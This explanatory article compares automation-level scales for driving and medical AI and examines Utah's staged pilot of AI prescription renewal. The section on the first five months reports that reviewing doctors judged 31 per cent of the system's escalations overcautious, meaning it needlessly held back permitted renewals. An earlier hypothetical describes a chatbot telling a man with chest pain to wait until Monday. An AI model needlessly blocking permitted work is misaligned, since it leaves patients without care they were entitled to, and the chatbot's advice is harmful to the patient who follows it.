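# Staged levels of automation for AI in clinical and legal advice

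## What is a level of automation, and why use levels for advice?

A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how a machine and a person divide a task. Engineers drew up such scales for remotely controlled machines in the 1970s and later for cars. Regulators, professional bodies and companies now apply the idea to AI systems that give medical and legal advice, mostly to decide how much of the advice a licensed professional must check.

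Suppose a woman who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years needs a repeat prescription. She answers questions from an AI system, which reads her record, checks for reasons not to renew and drafts a new prescription. In the first months of the programme, a doctor reads every draft before the pharmacy receives it (prior review). Later, the system sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and the doctor reads all of them afterwards (retrospective review). Later still, the doctor reads only one in twenty (sampling review). Utah's pilots of AI prescribing roughly follow these stages.

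The same software, with the same blind spots, could have been in use from the first month to the last. It began as an assistive system, whose output a professional weighs before anything happens, and ended as an autonomous system, whose output takes effect without a professional first approving it. The change was in how work was divided between the software and the professional, which is what the scales describe.

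### Ten levels and four functions

An influential early scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles, manipulator arms and sensors from a distance, and how that work varies with the degree of automation. Their ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that neither asks nor reports. Applied to the prescription, they look like this:

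| Level | Division of work | The repeat prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The doctor writes the renewal unaided |
| 2–4 | The computer offers options and, higher up, narrows them or recommends one | The system proposes doses; the doctor chooses and writes the prescription |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The renewal goes out once the doctor approves it |
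| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The renewal goes out at five o'clock unless the doctor stops it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | The renewal goes out and the doctor receives a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request | The doctor can look the renewal up |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its own rules determine whether the person hears of it | The doctor receives notice of some renewals, which the system selects |
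| 10 | The computer acts without involving the person | No doctor hears of the renewal |

The programme starts at level 5 and jumps to level 7 when the doctor's approval is no longer required. The next change, from reading every prescription to reading one in twenty, is large for the patient but leaves the programme at level 7, because the system still acts first and reports afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank's levels cover what the machine reports but not how much of it anyone reads.

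The levels are also hard to tell apart when classifying real systems. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* (Lopes, Faria and Santos, 2024) classified 43 published healthcare studies on the ten levels. It set three conditions for each level and required a system to meet at least one. But the conditions for levels 7 to 10 are identical, and one condition (access to data for evaluating the situation) appears at every level from 2 upwards. Under a literal reading, any system with access to such data qualifies for nine levels at once. The reviewers presumably relied on the short description of each level, which does differ.

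More oddly, the high levels in their results went mainly to predictive components, which forecast what will happen to a patient or a hospital, and the lower levels to prescriptive components, which recommend what to do about it. So a program that computes a risk score unaided, but makes no decision, can rank above one that recommends a treatment.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already addressed this problem by splitting automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of the single number Sheridan and Verplank gave it. This resolves the puzzle of the risk-score program, which rates high on analysis and low on decision.

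In the prescription case, the four functions also reveal a limit of the doctor's review that the ten levels hide. The system acquires information (it reads the record and questions the patient), analyses it (it looks for drug interactions and overdue blood tests), decides (renew, refuse or refer) and acts (it transmits the prescription). Under prior review, the doctor controls the decision and the action but not the acquisition of information. If the system never asked whether the patient is pregnant, the draft still looks complete, and the doctor can fix the omission only by going back to the patient. "A doctor reviews it" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which of the four functions the doctor reviews.

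Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Researchers dispute whether any model of levels can predict that change. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that the existing models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. A level is useful for describing who is supposed to do what, but much less useful for predicting whether a doctor will still be reading carefully after eight months.

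### The six driving levels

The most familiar scale of automation is the one for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A system's level depends on whether it steers, controls speed, or does both, and whether it also watches the road and responds to what is there. It also depends on whether the system brings the car to safety by itself when it cannot carry on, which SAE calls fallback, and whether it works only under certain conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather. Those conditions are its operating domain (SAE's term is "operational design domain").

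Driving automation has six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a level 2 system does both. A level 3 system does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for, while a person stands ready to take over. A level 4 system does the same without needing a person to take over if something goes wrong. A level 5 system can do all this wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could drive.

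Levels 2 and 3 differ in who monitors the road, though they can feel the same from the driver's seat because the car steers and brakes by itself in both. At level 2 the driver must keep watching the road and supervising the system, because the system cannot recognise some events. At level 3 the system monitors the road. Under SAE International's definition, the person need not supervise, but must respond when the system requests it or when something has plainly broken, such as the suspension. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor", and from level 3 the system drives. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an explainer for general readers, gives a simpler test: anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

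SAE has since moved this point into the short names of the levels. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), which replaced the 2021 edition this September, renames level 2 from "partial driving automation" to driver support "with continual driver supervision necessary". Level 3 is automated driving that needs a human after an alert or an evident malfunction.

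Each step up this scale changes something different. Going from level 1 to 2 adds a second automated control, from 2 to 3 hands the monitoring to the system, from 3 to 4 hands over the fallback, and from 4 to 5 removes the limits on the operating domain. This helps explain why SAE International calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal. They name different arrangements, and the distance between two of them has no meaning. For SAE, the levels are also never fractional, although the car industry sells systems as "level 2+".

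Prior review of prescriptions resembles level 2 because the doctor, like the driver, must keep watching. Sampling review, in which a doctor reads one prescription in twenty, is closer to an audit and matches none of the six driving levels. Nobody monitors each prescription as it goes out, and nobody stands by to take over unless the programme adds a hard stop, a condition under which the system must refuse or hand the case to a human.

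SAE's levels describe the roles that the designer intends, whatever people actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This uncomfortable feature carries over to levels for advice, where a doctor who approves two hundred drafts without reading them still counts as performing prior review.

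### What people mix together in the word "level"

When a company announces that its product has reached some level of automation, people tend to take this as a claim about the product's ability, and often also about legal approval, human oversight and liability. Each of these four can change without the others, as the car industry has shown.

According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns a driving system's level based on what the system is designed to do, and no one can answer the classifying questions empirically. The level also sets a minimum capability but no maximum. No one can therefore determine the level from a test drive, and a level 2 system may be technically able to do more than its maker claims. Similarly, software that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign may be as accurate as software that sends them without a signature.

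Whether a car may drive at level 3 depends on the country it is in. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes a United Nations regulation that now covers level 3 driving at up to 130 kilometres an hour with automated lane changes. Each country must still write the regulation into national law, and only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. A car that leaves Germany for a country that has not done so loses its permission to drive this way, even though its abilities have not changed.

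SAE's levels 2 and 3 differ in who reviews. They don't determine who is liable for harm, and SAE calls them "technical rather than legal". S&P Global nevertheless draws the line for liability between the same two levels, with the driver responsible at level 2 and the manufacturer liable from level 3 upwards. This is a market analyst's generalisation, and liability ultimately depends on each country's law, but it fits what carmakers are doing. BMW is discontinuing its level 3 system in this year's facelift of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Both companies are bringing out advanced level 2 systems. Liability only partly explains these changes. Few buyers wanted the level 3 option because it cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on approved German motorways.

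It is plausible to infer that a company selling medical or legal AI has a reason to call its product assistive, even when the professional adds little, if that label leaves the professional answerable for mistakes.

### Level, stage and gate

A level includes no dates and no test, so a staged programme needs two more terms. A stage is a period of deployment with a fixed amount of human review. A gate is the condition that a tool must meet to pass from one stage to the next. In the prescription case, the first stage might last for 500 drafts, all under prior review. The gate might be 98 per cent concordance (the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the system), with no dangerous error among the disagreements. These numbers are invented, but any real gate needs numbers or something equally definite.

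Levels and stages do not correspond one to one. The second stage of the prescription programme (full retrospective review) and the third (sampling) are both at level 7 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. The operating domain can also change while the level and stage stay the same. Suppose the programme adds blood thinners to its list of drugs. The doctor still samples one prescription in twenty, and the level is still 7, but the evidence for moving to this stage came from other drugs. Someone has to decide, without help from the level number, whether the new drugs should go back to the first stage.

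The driving scale does not require a manufacturer to prove itself at level 2 before it designs a level 3 system, and SAE International now states explicitly that its taxonomy is not a safety standard. Governments can attach conditions for approval to the levels, as China has done. Global Times, in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, reported that from July 2027 level 3 and level 4 systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Checks on the manufacturer, a review of its safety case and confirmatory tests are to establish this. The September 2024 version of the standard was only a recommendation. Each driving system must meet the standard before deployment, whereas in a staged programme for advice the tool is already in use on real patients or clients while it qualifies for the next stage.

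### Why advice is a harder case than driving

Without levels, a regulator of advice has little choice but to ban a system or allow it without restrictions. With levels, the regulator can allow renewals of blood pressure tablets under sampling review but require prior review for opioids, and everyone involved can know what the doctor's job is. SAE International gives similar reasons for its own scale, chiefly that it clarifies the human's role and helps lawmakers decide what a rule should cover.

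In one respect, advice suits staging better than driving does, because a professional can review it before anyone acts on it. A doctor can approve a prescription before the pharmacy fills it, and a lawyer can read a letter before the client sends it, whereas nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel in advance. Such review is slow and costs money.

Most of the other differences make advice harder. A crash is seen at once, usually by several people, and it leaves wreckage to examine. Mistakes in advice may be noticed late or never. A tablet at the wrong dose can damage the kidneys over months, and when the damage appears, the patient's illness is as plausible a cause as the prescription. A defect in a will may be discovered only after the person who signed it has died. A tenant who is wrongly told she has no claim may never find out. A year without reported crashes is some evidence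 that a driving system works, but a year without reported errors is much weaker evidence for an advice system, because mistakes can go undetected.

The person who monitors is also in a different position. A driver at level 2 can see the road directly, even when the car's sensors miss something, and could be hurt in a crash. The reviewing doctor often sees only the patient's record and the answers the system collected, and it is the patient who is harmed by an error. Once there is little professional review, only the patient or client is left to notice errors, but professional advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it.

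Advice systems also cannot always stop safely. SAE's higher levels rely on a "minimal risk condition", in which the car pulls onto the shoulder, switches on its hazard lights and waits. If an advice system declines to renew insulin, or refers a tenant to a lawyer the day before her deadline, the patient still needs the insulin and the deadline still passes. The safety of a hard stop therefore depends on the human service that takes over. The system must also detect when to stop. SAE expects level 3 and level 4 systems to detect the limits of their operating domain, and a car can sense rain or read its position. To tell whether a patient falls inside its domain, an advice system may need to know about a symptom that she did not think worth mentioning.

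Licensing also makes advice different from driving. Most adults can get a driving licence, and at level 2 a licensed driver is in the driver's seat anyway. Many jurisdictions reserve advice on a person's own case for doctors or lawyers, so a system that advises without a licence may be doing something the law forbids to everyone outside the profession, however well it does it. In legal work, this offence is called the unauthorised practice of law. A car company can assign its product a level and then look for countries that allow it, but a company that wants to remove prior review by a doctor or lawyer often needs an exemption or a change in the law before its first autonomous stage can begin.

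## How do medical scales define their levels?

Medicine has several scales of automation, and a product can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another. Most of them borrow their level numbers from the scale for driving automation but use different criteria to separate the levels. A hospital therefore learns very little from a "level 3" rating unless it knows which scale the rating comes from.

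### Monitoring, backup and the need for a radiologist

In a 2020 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed five levels for medical AI because they found the usual division into assistive and fully autonomous too coarse. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The level depends on who monitors the patient and responds when something happens, whether there is a human backup, and how narrow the medical field, health system and patient group are.

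On the scale proposed by Bitterman and colleagues, a program that tracks heart rhythms on a ward is decision support if it displays the rhythm and suggests what might be wrong, but leaves the decision to a clinician. If it decides when to start treatment while a doctor stands by to take over, it is conditional automation. Without the doctor on standby, it is high automation, and if it could do the same for any patient in any hospital, it would be full automation. Bitterman and colleagues thought full automation unlikely in the near term, because each new field and population needs a fresh clinical evaluation. They also made an early argument for staging, in which every such system would have to pass safety tests as an assistive tool before anyone evaluated it as an autonomous one.

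*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) adapts the levels of driving automation to the reading of medical scans. In effect, its levels differ in when the software needs a radiologist. At levels 0 to 2, it always needs one. Level 1 covers digital aids such as contrast adjustment. At level 2 the software can sort scans by urgency, but a radiologist must approve every diagnosis. At level 3 it diagnoses alone when conditions match those of its training, and a radiologist must be available when they don't. At level 4 it requests human help only in complex cases. At level 5 it handles the whole case, from the first diagnosis to the written report.

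The condition attached to level 3 matters in practice. Ghuwalewala and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector developed on scans from Hong Kong hospitals, which did very well on Chinese data but worse on German data, where the patients were different. The top two levels are less convincing. Level 4 systems must already work "independently of conditions", so the limits on where a system can operate disappear one level earlier than they do for cars, and level 5 seems to add little beyond writing the report. Ghuwalewala and colleagues also predict that human radiologists will keep making the final decision, with AI doing preliminary work under their supervision, so they do not seem to expect the upper half of the scale to be reached.

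### The American Medical Association's categories

The American Medical Association publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes American doctors and insurers use to record medical services. Its *CPT Appendix S* sorts software by what it produces and what role that output has in care, and people apply this scale to real products every year.

- **Assistive** software supplies relevant data without deriving a score or category and without drawing a conclusion. An example is computer-aided detection, which marks places on an image that a doctor might otherwise miss.
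- **Augmentative** software derives a number or category that differs in kind from the input, beyond adding, averaging or measuring. One program estimates the blood flow through a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan. The doctor interprets the result.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, gave retinal imaging as the example.

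The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must decide whether to follow the recommendation. At Level II the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, and the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to do so, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III the software starts the action by itself and continues until a doctor intervenes. These levels resemble the approval, veto and act-first steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

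The AMA calls software autonomous based on how it gets from input to conclusion, regardless of what happens to the conclusion afterwards. The term can mislead, because a doctor weighs every recommendation from a Level I system before anything is done, and most people would call such a system assistive.

When the panel responsible for the codes first considered the taxonomy in 2021, only one code classified as AI existed. It has since accepted 43, for uses including cardiology and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. In May 2026 the panel revised the definitions because applicants and reviewers could not tell the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative.

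The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might draw, but the 2026 revision treats "likelihood of" as typical wording for assistive output. A risk score is classed as augmentative, so two programs built on the same model could fall into different categories if one printed "suggestive of heart failure" and the other a score of 72. Two requirements give the panel some protection against relabelling. A company must document that an augmentative output contributes to patient management, and a novel score needs evidence of its effect on that management. Even so, the category describes the software's output and indicates little about its ability.

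The wording of Level III also changed between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 version, a doctor had to take the initiative to contest what the software did, and no one was required to review it. The 2026 version requires oversight and review of performance, "typically over multiple interventions". This is a form of retrospective review, though the AMA doesn't specify how many cases to review or how often.

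### A clinical operating domain for dentistry

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) separates levels mainly by how much the software may do by itself. At L0, the dentist uses passive tools. L1 software highlights findings or fills in charts, and L2 software recommends treatment for the dentist to approve or reject. L3 is the first level at which a system acts on the patient or the workflow. For example, a robot may guide the drill for an implant along a path the dentist has approved. An L4 system runs a multi-step process and refers exceptions to a clinician. An L5 system operates end to end, with oversight only afterwards. The paper's L5 example, a mobile dental unit for remote places, is hypothetical.

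Each rating comes with a clinical operating domain, which specifies the setting, the kind of patient, the procedure, the imaging equipment, the contraindications and how long a mistake remains correctable. The last item has no counterpart in the driving scale. An orthodontist can change a bad aligner plan made by software, but nobody can put back bone that a robot has wrongly removed. Two systems at the same level can therefore carry very different risks. A system that is safe for adults may also need a lower level for children, who have a mixture of milk and adult teeth and may not keep still.

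Shujaat rates functions separately because a single device often does several jobs. In one implant system, the module that outlines the anatomy for the dentist to confirm is at L2 and the robotic guidance is at L3. He asks for stronger evidence at higher levels: tests on existing data at L1 and L2, then a period in which the software runs silently alongside the dentist without affecting care, then prospective studies at L3. He acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework and that the profession has not agreed on it. The framework also lacks a basic check of whether two people using it would give a device the same rating.

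### Two products on four scales

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices. IDx-DR checks for this damage, called retinopathy, in photographs taken at a family doctor's practice, and reports the result without an eye doctor seeing the pictures. In a hospital that takes hundreds of chest X-rays a week, many of them normal, software such as ChestLink issues the final report on the films in which it finds nothing wrong and passes the rest to a radiologist. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* cites ChestLink in calling for closely supervised pilots of such systems.

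The table applies each scale's definitions to both products. The AMA itself classifies retinal imaging as autonomous, but the other ratings are interpretations of the definitions.

| Scale | What separates the levels | Retinopathy screening | Sign-off of normal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman and colleagues (1–5) | Who monitors and responds, who is the backup, how wide the domain is | 4 | 4 for films it signs off; 1 or 2 for the rest |
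| Ghuwalewala and colleagues (0–5) | When the software needs a radiologist | 3, 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 for films it signs off; 2 for the rest |
| AMA (assistive, augmentative, autonomous I–III) | What the output is, and how a doctor can stop what follows | Autonomous, probably Level I | Autonomous, but no level fits, for films it signs off; assistive for the rest |
| Shujaat (L0–L5) | How much the software may carry out by itself | L2 or L5 | L4 for films it signs off; L1 or L2 for the rest |

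Some of the disagreement comes from how the scales treat the width of a system's domain. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives* places IDx-DR at full automation, the top of a five-level scale. Bitterman and colleagues, however, describe full automation as working in any medical setting. IDx-DR looks for one disease in people with diabetes, so by their definition it belongs one level lower. The confusion is understandable because the software does all of its small task. Shujaat's scale instead requires a system at its top level, L5, to have a highly restricted domain, so the label "level 5" alone doesn't show whether a system's domain is broad or narrow.

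A deeper disagreement is about whether a diagnosis is an action. Shujaat's checklist begins with whether the system can independently carry out a clinical action. A product that issues retinopathy reports only provides information, so this criterion puts it at L2 or below. But L2 requires a clinician to approve the output, and no clinician approves these reports. Shujaat also names remote screening units as an example of L5, which would put the same product at L5.

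The AMA handles this better by separating interpretation from the decisions that follow it. The screening is autonomous because the software interprets the photographs, and it is probably at Level I because the family doctor decides whether to refer the woman to a specialist. If the practice set its computer to book the specialist automatically unless the doctor cancelled, the product would move to Level II even though it would still interpret the photographs in the same way.

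This solution does not work for the chest X-rays. All three of the AMA's autonomous levels describe how a doctor accepts, stops or reverses an action, but a normal report leads to no action. The product's main danger is a missed tumour. If the software misses a small one, the patient goes home, there is no treatment to veto, and nobody has a reason to look at the X-ray again. Level I does not fit because no doctor judges the report, and Level III does not fit because it describes software that starts treatment.

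Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale has a different fault. Its levels overlap, so one product can fit several. The retinopathy software fits level 3 because it decides alone only under conditions like those of its training. It may also fit level 4, if it needs a person only when a photograph is too poor to grade, and it fits level 5 because it delivers a finished report. Someone could therefore justify a high level in a brochure or a low one to a regulator.

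The X-ray software also changes level from one patient to the next. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, which models its categories on the AMA's, counts flagging suspicious opacities on a chest X-ray as assistive. (It calls this "Level I", the label the AMA gives to its lowest autonomous level.) The software is therefore assistive when it flags a shadow for the radiologist and autonomous when it signs off the next film. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* has a middle category for such cases, partially automated systems, which make the medical decision but ask for human input in certain instances. The software fits this category, but the category does not distinguish a product that refers 1% of films to a human from one that refers 99%.

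Shujaat's rule is to rate a system at the highest level of execution it reaches within its domain, which makes the X-ray software L4. This seems the right default for a regulator, because the patients at greatest risk from an error are those whose films no radiologist reads. The regulator would still want to know what share of films go unread by a radiologist.

### A chatbot with no clinician present

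Every scale described so far assumes that a clinician is involved, but a patient may use a chatbot alone. Suppose a man with chest pain asks one whether he needs an ambulance, and it advises him to rest and see his doctor on Monday. This isn't decision support as Bitterman and colleagues use the term, because they mean support for a clinician's decision. The chatbot does fit the AMA's general definition of autonomous software, since it interprets the man's symptoms without a doctor's involvement. It doesn't fit any of the levels under that definition, because each has a qualified professional weigh the recommendation, stop the action or oversee the results. The man can ignore the advice, but he isn't qualified to review it.

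*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* gives a newer scale, designed for AI agents. At A0, "suggest-only", an agent makes recommendations but does nothing in other computer systems. At A1 it drafts documents for a human to sign, at A2 it takes limited actions after checks, and at A3 it completes multi-step tasks autonomously. The chatbot is at A0, the lowest level, because it only talks. The minimum controls at that level include a human keeping final responsibility for decisions, and in this case that human is the man with chest pain.

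*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots and AI in clinical care, rates similar work nearly the opposite way. Its scale runs from low through assistant and task-based to high autonomy, with structured patient intake and triage as a typical example of high autonomy. Its levels depend on how far the work proceeds before a clinician takes part, whereas the survey's levels depend on what the agent can do in other software.

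Wu and colleagues' approach is more sensible for advice to patients. The man carries out the recommendation himself by staying at home, so the chatbot can affect what happens to him without access to any other system. Because no professional approves the advice first, the chatbot is autonomous, even if it can only produce text. Shujaat comes close to this view when he writes that triage recommendations and recall instructions sent to patients are critical to safety and need audit and version control, but his six levels have no separate place for them.

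### Who decides, who acts and who answers for harm

Objections to one-dimensional scales predate most medical AI. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy, because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) listed the idea that autonomy has a single dimension as one of the myths of their field. In medicine, critics object that a single number fails to distinguish who decides, who acts and who is accountable for harm.

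Abramoff and Frank co-wrote the 2022 article that explains the AMA's taxonomy, but they expect different things of "autonomous" AI. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Frank, who co-chaired the group that wrote the taxonomy, says in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". A hospital that buys an "autonomous" product should therefore check what the contract says about oversight and liability.

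*When Doctors and AI Interact* disputes the assumption that, if medicine copies the driving levels, each step up moves some responsibility from the doctor to the designer or programmer. Bitterman and colleagues assigned liability in roughly this way. They held the clinician liable for errors with assistive systems, and for conditional automation they made liability depend on whether the software or the clinician who took over had caused the error. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects that "autonomy" is very hard to define for algorithms that depend on the many people who helped, directly or indirectly, to determine their instructions. A level number describes how much the doctor has withdrawn and does not identify any of those people.

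*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) rates a surgical robot separately on its autonomy, the complexity of its environment and the complexity of its task. A robot that moves pegs on a training board by itself and a robot that stitches living tissue by itself could have the same level of autonomy. Their other two ratings would differ, because success on a training board is very little evidence of surgical ability. Nagy and Haidegger adapted the idea from a framework for unmanned vehicles, which scores human independence, environment and mission from 1 to 10 each.

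Defenders of a single number can reply that nobody has to use it alone. Shujaat gives each function one level, based mainly on how much the system may do independently, and wants the domain, form of oversight, fallback and update policy stated beside it. People may still read only the number.

Wu and colleagues go further and propose that developers report clinical autonomy along four linked dimensions:

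- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the workflow can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable

For the X-ray software, the robot entry is blank because nothing moves. The four dimensions come from robotics, so this one does not apply to software that only gives advice. The AI can declare a film normal, and the workflow continues to a final report without a pause. For the last entry, the hospital would have to name the person responsible for a missed tumour, which none of the levels in the table requires. The midnight chatbot would have a similar profile, except that only the patient is available to override it. The last dimension arguably combines two questions, because the doctor who can override a system may not be the person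 held responsible when it fails.

With a profile like this, regulators can no longer compare every pair of systems, as they could with a single number. One system is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as high on all four dimensions and higher on at least one. Wu and colleagues do not divide their dimensions into steps, but if each had four, there would be 256 possible profiles, and two drawn at random could be ranked only about three times in ten. Real products could be ranked more often, since the dimensions tend to rise together, but many pairs still could not be. A law therefore cannot simply require prior review above a certain profile, and few patients would read four entries before using an app.

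Wu and colleagues evidently wanted a single label too, because their article includes a four-level scale as well as the four dimensions. In one of the article's diagrams, human intervention lowers the level of autonomy and robotic competence raises it. A very capable system under close supervision could therefore be placed at the same level as a mediocre one left alone, which is the problem the dimensions were meant to solve.

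A staged programme may not need to rank whole profiles. When it moves from retrospective to sampling review, only the human oversight changes, and the kinds of review have a natural order. A gate can use that order if the programme holds the other dimensions and the operating domain fixed. If the company replaces the model in the meantime, the reviews it has collected are of a different system.

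## How did Utah stage approval of AI prescribing?

Utah was apparently the first American state to authorise an AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system had to start with its renewals reviewed in advance, then qualify for lighter review. As of early November 2026, it and the four tools that followed all appear to still be in the first stage.

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, which suspends certain rules for a supervised trial. In October 2025 it signed a twelve-month contract with Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all the parties signed despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic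 for doing a licensed prescriber's work without a licence, or against the doctor whose name appears on the renewals, as long as the company follows an agreed procedure. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies, although the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### From request to pharmacy

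Suppose the woman from the opening example, who takes a blood pressure tablet, lives in Utah and uses Doctronic. She opens a free account, and an outside company verifies her identity. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it gives her an email address for technical support. She can ask for a doctor at any point, but the system does not automatically refer her to one when this check fails, so she could be left without tablets if the label is smudged.

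Next, the system queries Surescripts, a service that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the system questions her on eight points:

- the exact drug, the dose, and how and how often she takes it
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
- any side effects
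- her other medicines and supplements, which might interact with it
- recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests that are due
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The system then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It must escalate if the information conflicts, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. After escalation, the patient gets a telehealth appointment with a human, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the state's data sheet.

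The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

Apart from the photograph and the dispensing record, nearly all the system's information about the woman comes from her own answers. This became one of the main objections to the pilot.

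### Three stages without a pass mark

In Utah's first phase, which covered 250 patients under the original agreement, a doctor licensed in Utah reads every prescription renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors read all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors read 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the system's performance and patients' outcomes every year.

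The agreement names benchmarks for each stage but sets no numerical targets. The first-stage benchmarks are the share of eligible requests that the system approves, how often it agrees with the doctors, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. On these terms alone, Doctronic could finish the first stage with, for example, 60 per cent agreement. The second stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed.

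Doctronic needs approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to enter the second stage, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Officials can consider how serious a disagreement between the tool and a clinician was, which a percentage alone does not show. But without a pass mark announced in advance, nobody outside the office can tell whether the tool met the standard or the office lowered it. The office writes in the same document that a tool "ordinarily" has to reach a numeric agreement rate with the clinicians who check it, and its later agreements include such rates.

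Sources also differ on how the 250 are counted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relying on reporting by Politico in January 2026, described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, whereas the signed agreement has 250 patients in total. The office's FAQ explains most of the difference. Doctronic originally advanced after 250 prescriptions overall, but the office later changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office gives no date for the change, but the January reports already described the newer rule, so the parties may have followed it from early on.

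The FAQ describes even the old rule in terms of prescriptions, whereas the agreement uses patients. Doctronic says many people return almost at once to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients.

The change makes the first stage much longer. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes. If these are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list is free of prior review. Blood thinners, for example, would need 250 renewals of their own. Rarely requested drugs, such as some glaucoma drops, might stay under prior review for the entire pilot.

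The classes are still broad. "Mental Health and Brain Health", for example, includes sertraline for depression, donepezil for Alzheimer's disease and melatonin for insomnia. Nearly all of the 250 renewals required to release this group could be for antidepressants.

Accounts of the second stage also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. The agreement is the better authority, and the FAQ mentions no change to this requirement.

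### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from the first stage. Fierce Healthcare reported that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The system escalated the other 28 per cent. The doctors judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

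Out of 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. The doctor wanted more information before renewing six or seven of the 72, so prior review can catch some gaps in a system's questions. The doctor also thought about nine of the 28 needed no escalation. Overall, the first doctor agreed with the system on about 85 of the 100 requests.

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. This raised the share that at least one doctor found appropriate from 91 to 97 per cent. Marginal Revolution leads with the higher figure and calls the results "very reasonable". But this procedure can only raise the figure. A second doctor might also have objected to some renewals that the first had approved, and the published description doesn't mention anyone rechecking those.

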